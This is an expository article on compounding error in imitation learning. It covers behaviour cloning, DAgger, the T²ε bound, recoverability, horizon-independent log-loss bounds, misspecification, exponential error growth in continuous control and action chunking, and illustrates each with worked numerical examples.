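# Compounding errors in imitation learning, and Bayesian imitators that query their demonstrator

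## Background: imitating someone when your actions change what you see next

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns to act from examples supplied by a demonstrator, which may be a person or another program. Engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot arms and video games. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, add that it offers a way to study language models, which write text one piece at a time. Imitation learning is useful because, for many tasks, it is easy to show good behaviour but hard to write a formula that rewards only good behaviour.

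An imitator's actions affect what it sees next, so a small mistake can lead it into situations the demonstrator never encountered. It has no examples to follow there, which makes further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this compounding error. Many remedies have the imitator ask the demonstrator for more help, and some of these use Bayesian statistics to decide when to ask.

### States, policies and costs

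In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a program to steer a car in a racing game, using screen images and the steering of a human player. At each step the driver receives an observation (the image) and chooses an action (a steering angle). The history is everything the driver has observed and done so far. A state is any summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the future, such as the car's position, heading and speed.

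Sometimes a short summary of the past isn't enough to serve as the state. For example, a client's reply to today's email may depend on something a salesman wrote two years ago. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) therefore uses the whole history as the state. No state then occurs twice, so the imitator can't just look up what the demonstrator did the last time the same state occurred.

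A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or after each history. A human driver has a policy even if she could not write it down. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in a run.

Ross and colleagues assign each action in each state a cost between 0 and 1. For the car, the cost could simply be 1 for each step spent off the track and 0 otherwise. The total cost of a policy π, written J(π), is the expected sum of these costs over the T steps. If T is 1,000 and J(π) is 30, the car spends an average of 30 steps per run off the track. The imitator usually sees only what the demonstrator did, not the costs. Foster and colleagues let the demonstrator be any policy, even one that drives badly, and ask only how much worse the imitator does.

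### Guessing and steering

A passenger who sits next to the demonstrator and guesses, before each bend, which way she will turn the wheel is making passive predictions. She steers the car, so his guesses have no effect on what he sees next. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* describes prediction as "guessing the future, but not influencing it". Formally, the probability of a passive predictor's next observation depends only on past observations, while the probability of an agent's next observation also depends on the agent's past actions.

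Once the passenger takes the wheel, his guesses become actions. A wrong one moves the car, so the next image shows the road from an angle that the demonstrator might never have seen.

Whether a forecast affects what the forecaster sees next depends on how people use it. Traffic predictions, for example, change which roads drivers choose. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies a family of such cases, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome being predicted.

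The difference matters because most statistical learning theory assumes independent and identically distributed data. Independence means that one example carries no information about which example comes next. Identical distribution means all the examples come from the same source, including those the program is given after training. A program that sorts photographs of road signs can nearly meet both conditions, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

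Driving violates both conditions. Successive images from a moving car resemble each other, so they aren't independent even in the demonstrator's own recordings. This problem is fairly mild, and Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that training on small random batches drawn from many recordings makes the correlations less pronounced. Shuffling doesn't help with the second condition, that training images and later images come from the same distribution. The training images come from the demonstrator's driving and the later ones from the imitator's, so the distributions match only to the extent that the two drive alike. More laps by a demonstrator who never leaves the middle of the road add no information about what to do on the verge. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced compounding error to this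 dependence of later inputs on the learned policy, and derived a bound on the resulting loss in performance that grows with the square of the horizon.

### Behaviour cloning and its two error rates

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, does not address the problem. It splits recordings of the demonstrator into pairs of state and action and fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning, without querying the demonstrator further. When the actions are discrete, the usual penalty for a pair is −ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the imitator's policy gives to the demonstrator's action a in state s. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average penalty over the recordings.

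Such training controls the imitator's error on the demonstrator's states. The per-step error rate, ε, is the share of these states in which the imitator chooses a different action from the demonstrator. On the road, however, the imitator's error on its own states matters. Ross and colleagues write both errors using the same loss function, averaged over the states produced by the demonstrator's policy in the first case and by the imitator's policy in the second.

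An imitator's error rate can be much higher on the states it reaches itself than on the demonstrator's states. In an invented example, a road has a centre and an edge, and the demonstrator always keeps to the centre. In the centre, the imitator steers wrongly once in a hundred steps, and each error puts it on the edge. It has no examples of what to do there, and makes the correct move back to the centre only one time in ten. In the long run, it spends one step in eleven on the edge. Its error rate on its own states is then (10/11 × 1/100) + (1/11 × 9/10) = 1/11, or about 9 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent that a test against the demonstrator's recordings would measure.

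People who build self-driving cars call the two measurements open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. An open-loop test replays recorded driving and compares the program's choices with the recording. The program drives in a closed-loop test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them, because the program's actions never change the next scene. Closed-loop tests can measure both, but *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that safety confines them to simulation.

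Open-loop scores have some value as evidence. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites an analysis in which measures of how closely a program follows recorded trajectories failed to predict closed-loop performance. It also cites a finding from the driverless-car company Waymo that, within one family of network designs, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as data and computing power grew. The relation did not hold between families. Comparing errors on the demonstrator's states can therefore rank two versions of the same system but mislead about which of two different systems drives better.

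The same gap occurs in text. A language model that learns to operate websites from a stronger model's recordings trains on pages and partial answers that the stronger model produced, but in use it continues from its own. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes this as behaviour cloning, with the usual result that errors compound.

Santana lists several causes of errors on the demonstrator's states: a network too small to represent the demonstrator's policy, recordings that miss part of the task, randomness in the environment, noisy sensors, and demonstrators who hesitate or overshoot. None of these causes is specific to imitation, but an imitator's first error also changes what it sees next.

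### Prediction with several models at once

Behaviour cloning produces a single policy, which need not indicate which of its predictions are guesses. A Bayesian imitator keeps a collection of demonstrator models, each a hypothesis about the demonstrator's policy, and gives each model a weight. The weights before any data are the prior. After observing each action, the imitator uses Bayes' rule to update the weights. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The new weights are the posterior. To predict, the imitator takes the average of the models' predictions in proportion to their weights, called the mixture.

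Suppose the track forks into two branches that both lead to the finish, and the demonstrator chooses afresh on each lap. She goes left with probability 2/3 under model A and 1/3 under model B. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses a coin with these two possible biases and argues that, without other information, each should get a prior weight of 1/2. The mixture then gives "left" a probability of 1/2.

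She goes left, so model A's weight becomes 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and model B's becomes 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the mixture's probability for "left" on the next lap is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. After a second left, the weights are 4/5 and 1/5 and the probability is 3/5. Each left doubles the odds in favour of A and each right halves them. Once she has gone left ten more times than right, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the mixture's prediction is almost exactly model A's.

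A classical result, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1978, limits the expected total error of a mixture's predictions. The error at each step is the squared Hellinger distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, which is the sum over all outcomes of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. If the true model has prior weight w, the expected sum of these errors is at most ln(1/w), however many steps there are.

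The bound is small. It is ln 2, about 0.69, in the fork example, and about 13.8 if the true model starts with a weight of one in a million. Doubling the number of equally weighted candidates adds only 0.69. If the true source always produces one fixed sequence, the probability that the mixture assigns at each step to outcomes that don't occur, summed over all time, is at most ln(1/w).

This result depends on three conditions. The first is that the true model is in the collection, an assumption called realizability. The second is that the predictor computes the mixture exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyzes what happens when it does not. If a predictor differs from the exact mixture by a total of η bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another), its extra error under the true model can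 be of order η/w. With η at a hundredth of a bit and w at one in a million, that is in the thousands, against 13.8 for the exact mixture. In the paper's worst case, the predictor performs perfectly except after an opening that the true source always produces but to which the mixture assigns very low probability. Averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weights, the extra error is only of order η, so the large errors occur with demonstrators to whom the prior gave little weight.

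The last condition is that the predictor is passive. The passenger sees every turn the demonstrator makes, whether or not he guessed it, and his weights improve each time. Once he drives, his steering determines the next scene, and nobody shows him what she would have done there. Cohen and colleagues also contrast sequence prediction, where every observation is informative about the true source, with their own setting, where the imitator rarely sees the demonstrator act. The logarithmic bound does not carry over directly to that setting, so their imitator acts only where its leading models agree and otherwise asks the demonstrator.

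### Second chances, and what counts as deviation

How much harm an error does depends on whether the environment restarts. In a restarting environment, each run ends after a limited number of steps and the next starts over, as when a simulator puts the car back on the starting line. Steps within a run depend on each other, but the runs are separate draws from the same source, so standard statistics apply to whole runs. DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues in which the demonstrator labels states the learner reaches, relies on repeated runs of this kind.

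Cohen and colleagues observed in 2022 that all the existing formal work on imitation assumed an environment that restarts. They compare a driver who gets a new car after every crash with one who has only one car. Simulation can sometimes substitute for restarts, since an imitator can crash a simulated car as often as it likes, but only if the simulator is accurate enough. As a case where simulation would fail, they describe a sales representative at a software company who writes to potential clients. A relationship with a real client can't be restarted, and no simulator could anticipate what the many different clients will want.

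A claim that an imitator stays close to its demonstrator can mean three different things. The weakest is that, after a given history, the imitator's probabilities for the next action are close to the demonstrator's. Closeness in this sense doesn't guarantee similar outcomes, since two drivers who agree on 999 steps out of 1,000 can still finish in different towns if the remaining step was a junction.

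We can also compare the imitator with the demonstrator by the difference between their costs, J. Harmless differences in behavior, such as taking the other branch of a fork when both are equally good, don't affect this measure, but it can also miss harmful ones. Suppose the demonstrator scrapes a barrier in one run out of a hundred, while the imitator never scrapes anything but drives off a bridge in one run out of a hundred. If the cost function assigns a cost of 1 to either event, the two have the same expected cost.

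The most demanding comparison is between the imitator's and the demonstrator's probability distributions over whole histories. If these nearly coincide, every event has nearly the same probability under both, and any cost with a fixed upper limit is nearly the same too. The reverse does not hold, as the bridge example shows. Cohen and colleagues aim for this kind of closeness because they think the purpose of imitation is for events to unfold as they would have under the demonstrator. It also lets them treat rare events separately. They argue that a rise in the chance of some accident from 1 to 2 per cent should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent, because people may have had very good reasons for keeping the second accident so rare.

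## Why one mistake leads to more

Engineers encountered the problem before anyone had a theory of it. In the late 1980s, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. He had trained it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads seen from many positions and angles. He hoped to train later versions on live images while a person drove, but warned that the network would need to see how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. In a later paper, he explained that a person who steers down the middle of the road never gets into the misaligned positions from which the network will sometimes have to recover, so live training would not show it how to do so.

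More recordings of the same kind don't fix this. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a textbook chapter, describes a program that learned to steer in a racing game by behaviour cloning. It failed three or four times per lap on average, and kept failing several times per lap however much data it had. The program wasn't too simple, because a linear predictor was rich enough for the task. Nor had it merely memorised its examples, because its errors on recordings held back from training were close to its errors on the training recordings. The Register (2018) reported a similar weakness in a Waymo model trained on the equivalent of 30 million examples. The model responded properly to stop signs and traffic lights, but behaved poorly when something pushed it off its usual path, and sometimes got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

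### A bound that grows with the square of the horizon

The theorem that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010 limits how much damage such errors can do. Suppose the demonstrator always chooses the same action in the same state, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let π be the imitator's policy, π* the demonstrator's, and ε the imitator's error rate on the demonstrator's states, averaged over the T steps of a run. Then

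J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

To prove this, let the imitator and the demonstrator drive identical cars from the same starting point and with the same luck, so that the same action in the same state has the same result for both. The cars stay together until the imitator first chooses a different action.

Let ε_t be the probability that the imitator would choose differently from the demonstrator in the state the demonstrator reaches at step t. These probabilities add up to Tε over the whole run. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that the imitator has departed from the demonstrator by step t is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t, which is at most Tε.

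The two cars incur the same costs until their actions first differ. From that step on, the imitator's cost can exceed the demonstrator's by at most 1 per step. Its expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε on any one step and T × Tε = T²ε over the run.

Ross and Bagnell's own proof also divides the run at the first mistake. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) restates the proof's main steps and adapts them to tasks such as robotic grasping, where a run either succeeds or fails and only the last step can carry a cost. The bound then drops to Tε. In the original bound, one factor of T thus comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps on which that mistake can add cost.

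Some imitators do as badly as the theorem allows. Suppose an imitator errs only on the first step, in 1 per cent of runs, and every step of those runs costs 1. If T is 1,000 and the demonstrator incurs no cost, the imitator's expected cost is 10. Its error rate ε on the demonstrator's states, averaged over the run, is 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001, so T²ε is also 10. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the 2010 paper with a total cost of (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. An imitator has this cost if it incurs a cost of 1 on every step in a fraction εT of runs and matches the demonstrator in the rest.

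Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, extended this to the family of methods that compare the imitator with the demonstrator only on the demonstrator's recorded states. They proved that a policy with an error of at most ε on that comparison can still, in some environments, do worse than the demonstrator by an amount of order εT². A better training algorithm can't improve the guarantee if it only ensures a low error on that comparison, though stronger assumptions about the learning problem can remove the dependence on T.

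### How fast the cost grows

Swamy and colleagues use an old example called Cliff, in which a single wrong action puts the imitator in a state it can never leave. Suppose it errs with probability ε on each step until it falls, and every step from the first error onwards costs 1. The chance that it has erred by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over all T steps gives the expected cost:

T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε.

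With ε = 0.001, the imitator loses about 4.9 steps on average when T = 100 and about 368 when T = 1,000. If each error affected only a single step, the figures would be 0.1 and 1. An imitator that agrees with its demonstrator 99.9 per cent of the time can therefore lose more than a third of a 1,000-step run.

For runs much shorter than 1/ε steps, the cost is close to εT²/2. This is half the theorem's bound, because the first mistake comes on average halfway through the run. In longer runs the cost grows more slowly, since it cannot exceed T.

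Kääriäinen (2006) found quadratic growth in a case where mistakes are reversible. His example, which Ross and colleagues report, is a program that predicts each symbol in a sequence from the one before. Suppose the sequence alternates between 0 and 1, and with probability ε the program repeats the previous symbol when it should switch. In training it always receives the correct previous symbol, so each slip causes one mistake. In use it receives its own previous output, so one slip puts it out of step, and every symbol is wrong until a second slip corrects it.

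If the program is wrong at one step with probability q, it is wrong at the next with probability q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε: either it was wrong and didn't slip, or it was right and did. Starting from a correct symbol, the probability of being wrong at step t works out as (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. The sum over T steps is the expected number of mistakes in Kääriäinen's formula:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

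For small ε, this also grows with the square of T at first. Eventually the program is wrong half the time, no better than tossing a coin. The table compares the two examples at ε = 0.001.

| Steps (T) | One step lost per error (Tε) | Cliff | Kääriäinen's sequence | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 284 | 1,000 |
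| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 4,750 | 100,000 |

At 1,000 steps and beyond, the upper bound is no longer informative, because a run of T steps can't cost more than T anyway.

### Recoverability

Handing control to the demonstrator after the first mistake would not help in Cliff, but on an ordinary road it usually would, because she could steer back to the centre. Ross and colleagues express this difference with a constant, u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator makes every later choice. A task is recoverable if u is small.

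Formally, let π*(s) be the action the demonstrator would take in state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected cost, from now to the end of the run, of taking action a in s and then following the demonstrator's policy. The constant u is an upper bound on Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) for every action, at every step, in every state the imitator can reach.

The imitator's extra cost then has a second bound, which uses a different error rate. Let ε′ be the rate at which the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator on the states that the imitator itself reaches. (Ross and colleagues use the letter ε for this as well.) The bound is

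J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′.

In the proof, the imitator controls the first t steps of a run and the demonstrator controls the rest. The expected cost is J(π*) when t = 0, because the demonstrator controls every step, and J(π) when t = T, because the imitator does. Each time t increases by one, the expected cost changes, and the T changes from t = 0 to t = T add up to J(π) − J(π*).

Each such change moves the handover from just before step t to just after it, so only the action at step t can differ. The imitator drives the first t − 1 steps either way, so the distribution of states at step t is the same, and it is the imitator's own. The demonstrator drives from step t + 1 either way. The cost rises by at most u if the imitator chooses a different action from the demonstrator's at step t, and otherwise doesn't change. The expected increase is therefore at most u times the probability that the imitator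 errs at step t. These probabilities add up to Tε′ over all T steps, so the total expected increase is at most uTε′.

The size of u depends on how quickly the effects of a mistake fade. Ross and colleagues point out that u doesn't grow with T if the demonstrator returns within a few steps to roughly the states she would have been in without the mistake. Suppose the expected extra cost is at most 1 on the first step and is multiplied by r, a number below 1, on each later step. The total is then at most 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). If the effect halves at every step, u is at most 2, and if it shrinks by 1 per cent per step, u is at most 100.

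This definition depends on the cost function, which the imitator usually doesn't know. Swamy and colleagues therefore define recoverability with a constant that must hold for every reward function in a class of possible ones. They interpret the constant as the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

### Why a low error rate on recordings is not enough

When u is constant, uTε′ grows only in proportion to T. This doesn't solve the problem, because behaviour cloning controls ε, the error on the demonstrator's states, and ε′ can be much larger.

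One mistake leads to more partly because the imitator tends to err in states that the demonstrator rarely visits. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) analyses behaviour cloning with a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state. The imitator copies her exactly in every state that appears in the recordings, so it can err only in states that don't. She rarely visits those states, so they contribute little to ε, but an imitator that has made a mistake may spend almost all its time in them.

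The 2010 theorem also limits how far apart the two error rates can be. If the cost is 1 whenever the driver's action differs from the demonstrator's and 0 otherwise, the demonstrator's total cost is 0 and the imitator's is Tε′. The theorem then gives Tε′ ≤ T²ε, or ε′ ≤ Tε. Substituting this into the second bound gives uT × Tε = uT²ε. So if we know only the imitator's error rate on recordings, the bound still grows quadratically with T, even when u is small.

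The imitator on the road with a centre and an edge had an error rate of 1 per cent on the demonstrator's states and 1/11 on its own. Suppose each step on the edge counts as a loss of 1. The demonstrator would return to the centre at once, so a wrong action adds at most one step on the edge, and u = 1. In a run of 1,100 steps, the imitator spends about 100 on the edge, which matches uTε′ = 1 × 1,100 × 1/11 = 100. With the 1 per cent rate, the same formula would give only 11.

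To close this gap, DAgger collects the demonstrator's actions in the situations the imitator actually reaches, because the imitator only needs to do well in those. *An Invitation to Imitation* raises two objections to recording the demonstrator in every possible situation instead. There are far too many possible images, and perhaps no policy that the program can represent would do well on all of them.

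However, even an imitator with a low error rate on its own states can incur a large cost, because u can be as large as T. In Cliff, a wrong action on the first step loses all T steps, whoever acts afterwards. The imitator has no choices left at the bottom, so it makes at most one mistake per run. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, it makes 0.63 mistakes on average, so ε′ is 0.00063, which is lower than ε. Yet it loses 368 steps on average. This loss comes from a single error that nobody can repair, rather than from errors the program goes on making, as in Kääriäinen's sequence.

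Most tasks allow both minor and serious mistakes, and uTε′ can then greatly overstate the danger, because u is set by the worst possible mistake. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, and the imitator makes an average of ten slips on open road, each of which loses one step. Once in a thousand runs it also drives off a bridge halfway, which loses 500 steps. On average, it loses 10 + 500/1,000 = 10.5 steps per run. Since u is 500 and Tε′, the expected number of errors per run, is about ten, the bound is about 5,000. Adding up the steps lost to each mistake would give the right answer, but this requires knowing which mistakes are serious.

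Training on the imitator's own states can lower ε′ but doesn't change u, which depends on the environment, the costs and how well the demonstrator recovers from a mistake. The imitator can learn from driving off the bridge only if the environment can be restarted afterwards.

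## When plain imitation is enough and when errors grow fast

The T²ε bound limits how much worse the imitator can perform than the demonstrator, given the imitator's error rate ε on the demonstrator's states. It doesn't show how small ε becomes after training on n recorded runs. Foster and colleagues analysed both together and found that behaviour cloning can do much better than the bound suggests. If the demonstrator's policy is among those the imitator chooses from, longer runs need not make imitation any harder.

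They count rewards rather than costs, and assume that a run's total reward lies between 0 and R. A game that gives one point for reaching the finish has R = 1, however long it lasts, while a game that gives up to one point per step has R = T. The imitator chooses from a finite set Π of |Π| policies, and picks the one with the lowest log loss, which is the sum of −ln π(a|s) over every step of every recorded run.

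### From log loss to lost reward

The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations. The environment's factors are the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss also makes the whole recorded runs most probable.

Foster and colleagues measure how well this policy matches the demonstrator by the squared Hellinger distance, D², between the two distributions over whole runs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no run is possible under both. With probability at least 1 − δ,

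D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

where δ is the chance we accept of drawing an unrepresentative set of recordings.

A short calculation explains this bound. Suppose a wrong policy is at squared distance D² from the demonstrator's. For each recorded run, let r be its probability under the wrong policy divided by its probability under the demonstrator's. Over the demonstrator's runs, the average of √r is 1 − D²/2. For n independent runs, the product of the √r values has an average of (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). The wrong policy can be chosen only if this product is at least 1, and the probability of that is no greater than the product's average. Summing over all the policies, the chance of choosing one at least this far from the demonstrator's is at most |Π|e^(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound, which doesn't depend on T.

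To convert distance into lost reward, assume the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Let ρ be the probability that she and the imitator would choose different actions at least once during a run. If they never differ, they earn the same reward. Otherwise, the imitator loses at most R, so its expected loss is at most Rρ.

It makes no difference whether we measure ρ on the demonstrator's runs or on the imitator's, because the two see the same states until they first disagree. This avoids the extra factor of T that appeared when we converted the error rate on the demonstrator's states into one on the imitator's. Foster and colleagues also prove that ρ is at most 4D². Putting the steps together,

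lost reward ≤ 4R × D² ≤ 8R ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 recorded runs, and δ is 0.05. Then ln(|Π|/δ) is about 9.9, D² is at most 0.02, and the imitator loses at most 0.079R. If the only reward is one point for finishing, the maximum loss is 0.08 points, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn a point, the maximum loss is 7.9 points out of 100 or 792 out of 10,000, so it grows in proportion to T rather than T².

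### Why this doesn't contradict the T²ε bound

In the Cliff example, an imitator with an error rate ε of 0.001 lost 368 steps out of 1,000. That calculation held ε fixed as the run grew longer, but longer recordings also make mistakes easier to detect. If its errors are independent, a policy that errs once in 1,000 steps agrees with an entire 1,000-step recording 37 per cent of the time. It agrees with ten such recordings about once in 22,000 attempts. It takes a hundred 100-step recordings to detect its errors as reliably. For a given number of runs, the error rate that remains after training therefore shrinks roughly as 1/T. If ε = c/T, then T²ε is cT, which grows only linearly with T.

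Errors can also cluster in a few runs, and then ε need not shrink. Suppose one run in a thousand takes place in fog, none of the recordings were made in fog, and the imitator errs at every step in fog. Its error rate is 0.001 however long the runs are. For T = 1,000, the T²ε bound is 1,000 steps, but the imitator loses at most one step per run on average, because it can lose at most 1,000 steps in one run out of a thousand. The bound is loose because it allows for every error being the first in its run.

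The new bound avoids growth with T only if ln|Π| doesn't grow with T. This is plausible when the same network chooses every action, as in a language model. If the imitator learns a separate rule for each step, with ten candidates per step, then |Π| = 10^T and ln|Π| = 2.3T. If each step is worth up to one point, the bound is then quadratic in T again. DAgger can help here, because its guarantee replaces R with the recoverability constant u.

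Without such a structure, querying the demonstrator cannot improve the guarantee in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, has a loss on the order of T/n, even though u = 1. For a demonstrator who randomises, the guaranteed loss shrinks only as 1/√n.

Interaction can still help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In another of their examples, a run has only two steps. The demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a simple rule for the second action repairs any mistake in the first. Behaviour cloning has to learn the pattern, and a more complicated pattern takes more recordings to learn. DAgger can ignore the pattern and learn the repair from a few runs.

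### Testing the prediction

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on tasks whose length they could vary, including Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. The demonstrator was a trained neural network. The imitator started with random weights but had the same design, so it could in principle match the demonstrator. They scaled the rewards to keep R constant. As runs grew from 50 to 500 steps, the reward lost for a given number of recordings stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suspect that longer runs helped because each one contains more examples.

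The loss did grow with T when a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and it grew slightly in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, since longer bracket strings require a more complex policy. As evidence, they show that the demonstrator network's weights grew with T, much more in the bracket task than in the driving game. Weight size is only a rough proxy for complexity, so this explanation is less secure than the Walker2d result. Because the imitator and demonstrator share a network design, these experiments also don't show what happens when the imitator cannot represent the demonstrator's policy.

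### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

Statisticians call it misspecification when the demonstrator's policy is not among those the learner can choose. Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning with log loss then loses at most about R × (ln(|Π|/δ)/n + ε_apx), where ε_apx measures how far the best available policy is from the demonstrator's over whole runs. The bound has no explicit T, but ε_apx can grow with T.

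ε_apx is the χ² divergence, which weighs each run by how much the policy underestimates its probability. If the best available policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.999 at every step, the divergence over T steps is 0.999^(−T) − 1, which is 0.1 for 100 steps and 1.7 for 1,000. A bound of 1.7R is useless, because the imitator can't lose more than R. More recordings don't lower this divergence, since they shrink only the other term in the bound.

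*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines whether a better training method could avoid this growth. It studies the approximation factor, which is the ratio of the learned policy's error to that of the best available policy. For methods that train by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, this factor must grow at least in proportion to T in the worst case. The paper finds some room for improvement, but concludes that any efficient algorithm is unlikely to do substantially better in general. Whether an imitator that queries its demonstrator could do so is an open question. The paper also notes that its measure of misspecification may not suit language model training.

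Misspecification is common in robotics because the demonstrator often has information that the imitator lacks. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied three simulated walking robots: a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The demonstrator was a network with access to the simulator's full state, including the speed of the robot's body. The imitator normally had only the three latest observations, and a single image doesn't show speed. Song and colleagues trained imitators by behaviour cloning and DAgger. DAgger changes which situations the imitator trains on, but it can't supply information missing from the observations.

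They bound the resulting loss by how often the imitator would misjudge the hidden state. Suppose the imitator forms the best possible beliefs about the state from everything it has observed, picks a state at random according to those beliefs, and does what the demonstrator would do there. If the total reward is at most 1, the imitator's loss is at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the state it considers most likely is wrong. If that chance is 0.001 at every step, the bound is 0.2 for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it is 2, which is too large to be informative.

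Randomness in the environment makes the hidden state harder to infer. Song and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which imitation is competitive with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) as long as the environment is deterministic, but random dynamics can leave an error that imitation cannot remove. In their experiments, imitation also became less competitive as they added noise to the robots' motors.

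### Continuous control and exponential growth

When an action is a number, such as a steering angle, an imitator almost never matches the demonstrator exactly, and the argument from Hellinger distance can fail. If the demonstrator always steers at 3.00 degrees and the imitator at 3.01, no run is possible under both policies, so D² reaches its maximum of 2 even though the cars may stay close together. The outcome depends on whether small differences between the cars grow or fade.

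Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The car tends to straighten itself, so x halves at every step, and any steering is added to the halved value. The demonstrator doesn't steer and stays very close to the centre. An imitator might wrongly learn to steer by 0.6x, and the mistake would barely show in the recordings because x was almost 0 throughout. When the imitator drives, x is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 at every step, so a deviation of 0.0001 grows to 1.4 after 100 steps.

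Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can be unavoidable. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, summarise the results using two error measures. The first is the squared difference between the imitator's and the demonstrator's actions, summed over the demonstrator's runs. The second is the squared distance between the imitator and the demonstrator when each drives from the same starting point, capped at each step. Errors compound exponentially if the second measure is at least about C^T times the first, for some C greater than 1.

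The lower bounds depend on stability. Here, a system is stable if the effect of any disturbance after t steps is at most Krᵗ times the disturbance's size, where K and r < 1 are constants. As with recoverability, the total effect is then bounded, and a constant error of size η in the actions can move the system by at most Kη/(1 − r). Recoverability and stability limit the damage only while the demonstrator's policy, or the undisturbed system, governs what happens next.

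The first lower bound covers systems that are stable both on their own and under the demonstrator's control. On some of these systems, every learning method that produces a "simple" imitator still fails. A simple imitator responds smoothly to the current state and adds the same kind of randomness in every state. This failure happens because, as in the lane example, the imitator's own reactions can make a stable system unstable. More sophisticated policies can avoid it.

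If the system is unstable without the demonstrator's corrections, no method that learns only from her ordinary recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in every case. For example, a car's drift might grow from x to 1.1x at each step unless the driver corrects it. If x stays close to 0 in all the recordings, they don't show how she would respond to a larger drift. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that behaviour cloning avoids compounding error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the surrounding states.

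These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that every continuous task is this hard. Walker2d has continuous actions, yet Foster and colleagues found no growth in the imitator's loss up to 500 steps.

### Predicting several actions at once

Many robot imitators use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before taking a new observation. A common explanation for its success is that it shortens the horizon, which leaves fewer chances for errors to build up. An imitator that chooses a new sequence every ten steps makes 100 decisions in a run of 1,000 steps.

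Zhang and colleagues instead explain it by stability. They proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth when the system is stable on its own, because the imitator can't keep reacting badly to its own deviations. Suppose the imitator in the lane example oversteers on the first of ten actions and leaves the wheel alone for the other nine. Its deviation is multiplied by 1.1 once and then halved nine times, which leaves about 0.2 per cent of the original. Chunking doesn't solve the problem in unstable systems. For those, they propose adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data include her corrections.

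*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tests the shorter-horizon explanation using "delayed policies", which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so making fewer decisions cannot explain any advantage it has.

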